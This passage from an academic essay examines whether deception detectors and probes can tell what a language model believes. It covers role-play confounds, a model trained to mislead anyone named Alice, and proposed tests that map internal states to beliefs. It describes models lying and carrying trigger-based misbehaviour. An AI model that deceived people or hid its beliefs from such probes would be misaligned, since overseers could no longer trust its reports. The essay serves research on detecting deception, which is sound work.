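All these methods depend on researchers being able to tell what a model believes without using the methods themselves. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this is hard at best, and that for current language models there may be no determinate answer.

A simple reflex can be hard to tell apart from a plan. A dog that whines at the door and then goes out to play may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or may just have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. Researchers can similarly vary a model's situation to help distinguish between such explanations. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably learned to respond to the name, without wanting Alice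 to believe anything.

Role-play also makes lies hard to identify. Many tests of deception put the model in a fictional scenario that encourages it to deceive. If it then says something false, it may be lying or following an instruction to play a liar. A prompt can also seem to change what the model believes. Suppose a model says in one conversation that a drug is unsafe and in another, after reading an invented report of a successful trial, that it is safe. A researcher who compared the two answers might call the second a lie, although the model may have believed the report. The probe in Slocum and colleagues' experiment classified prompted facts as true, but the model often abandoned them when given arguments against them, so it is unclear whether it believed them or was playing a part.

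Smith and colleagues treat as a separate question what internal structure a model would need for a detector to work. Even if everyone agreed on what a model believed, there might be no accessible internal state that matched the belief. A model might report that a bridge is closed, plan a route around it and warn another driver, but work out that the bridge is closed by a different computation each time. An interpretationist would have good reason to attribute the belief, even though a probe might find nothing common to the three tasks. Dennett's chess program similarly brought its queen out early without representing any such aim. But a probe may also find nothing because it missed a state with a more complicated form, so a failed search is weak evidence that no such state exists.

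### Results that would bear on the mapping

A fairer test could use the belief that cakes bake at 450°F. Researchers would look for a single state that leads the model to use that temperature when it writes a recipe, programs an oven and plans a bakery's budget. If altering that state changed the temperature back to 350°F in all three tasks, without affecting what the model says about bread, the result would support a one-to-one mapping. The state would also have to be absent when the model only supposed that cakes bake at 450°F, or played a baker who thought so. To extend the mapping to belief in general, researchers would have to find the same relation between states and behaviour for beliefs about every other subject, including gravity and Indonesia.

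If the recipe and the budget each needed a separate change, even though the model's behaviour in both fitted the same belief, that would count against the mapping. It would be stronger evidence than a failed search, because the researchers would have found two states rather than failed to find one. The direct edits that changed one consequence of a fact but not the others are weak evidence of this, since they may just have been poor edits. If altering the model's belief about the temperature for cakes always changed a whole set of beliefs about baking, one state would underlie many beliefs, as in Lewis's map.

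Researchers would also need to repeat the test on other models. Ramsey and colleagues argued in 1990 that two networks could both accept that dogs have fur yet have nothing psychologically interesting in common. Different weights would not matter if the same formal description fitted the relevant states in both networks. If each model needed its own description, the mapping would hold at most within individual models.
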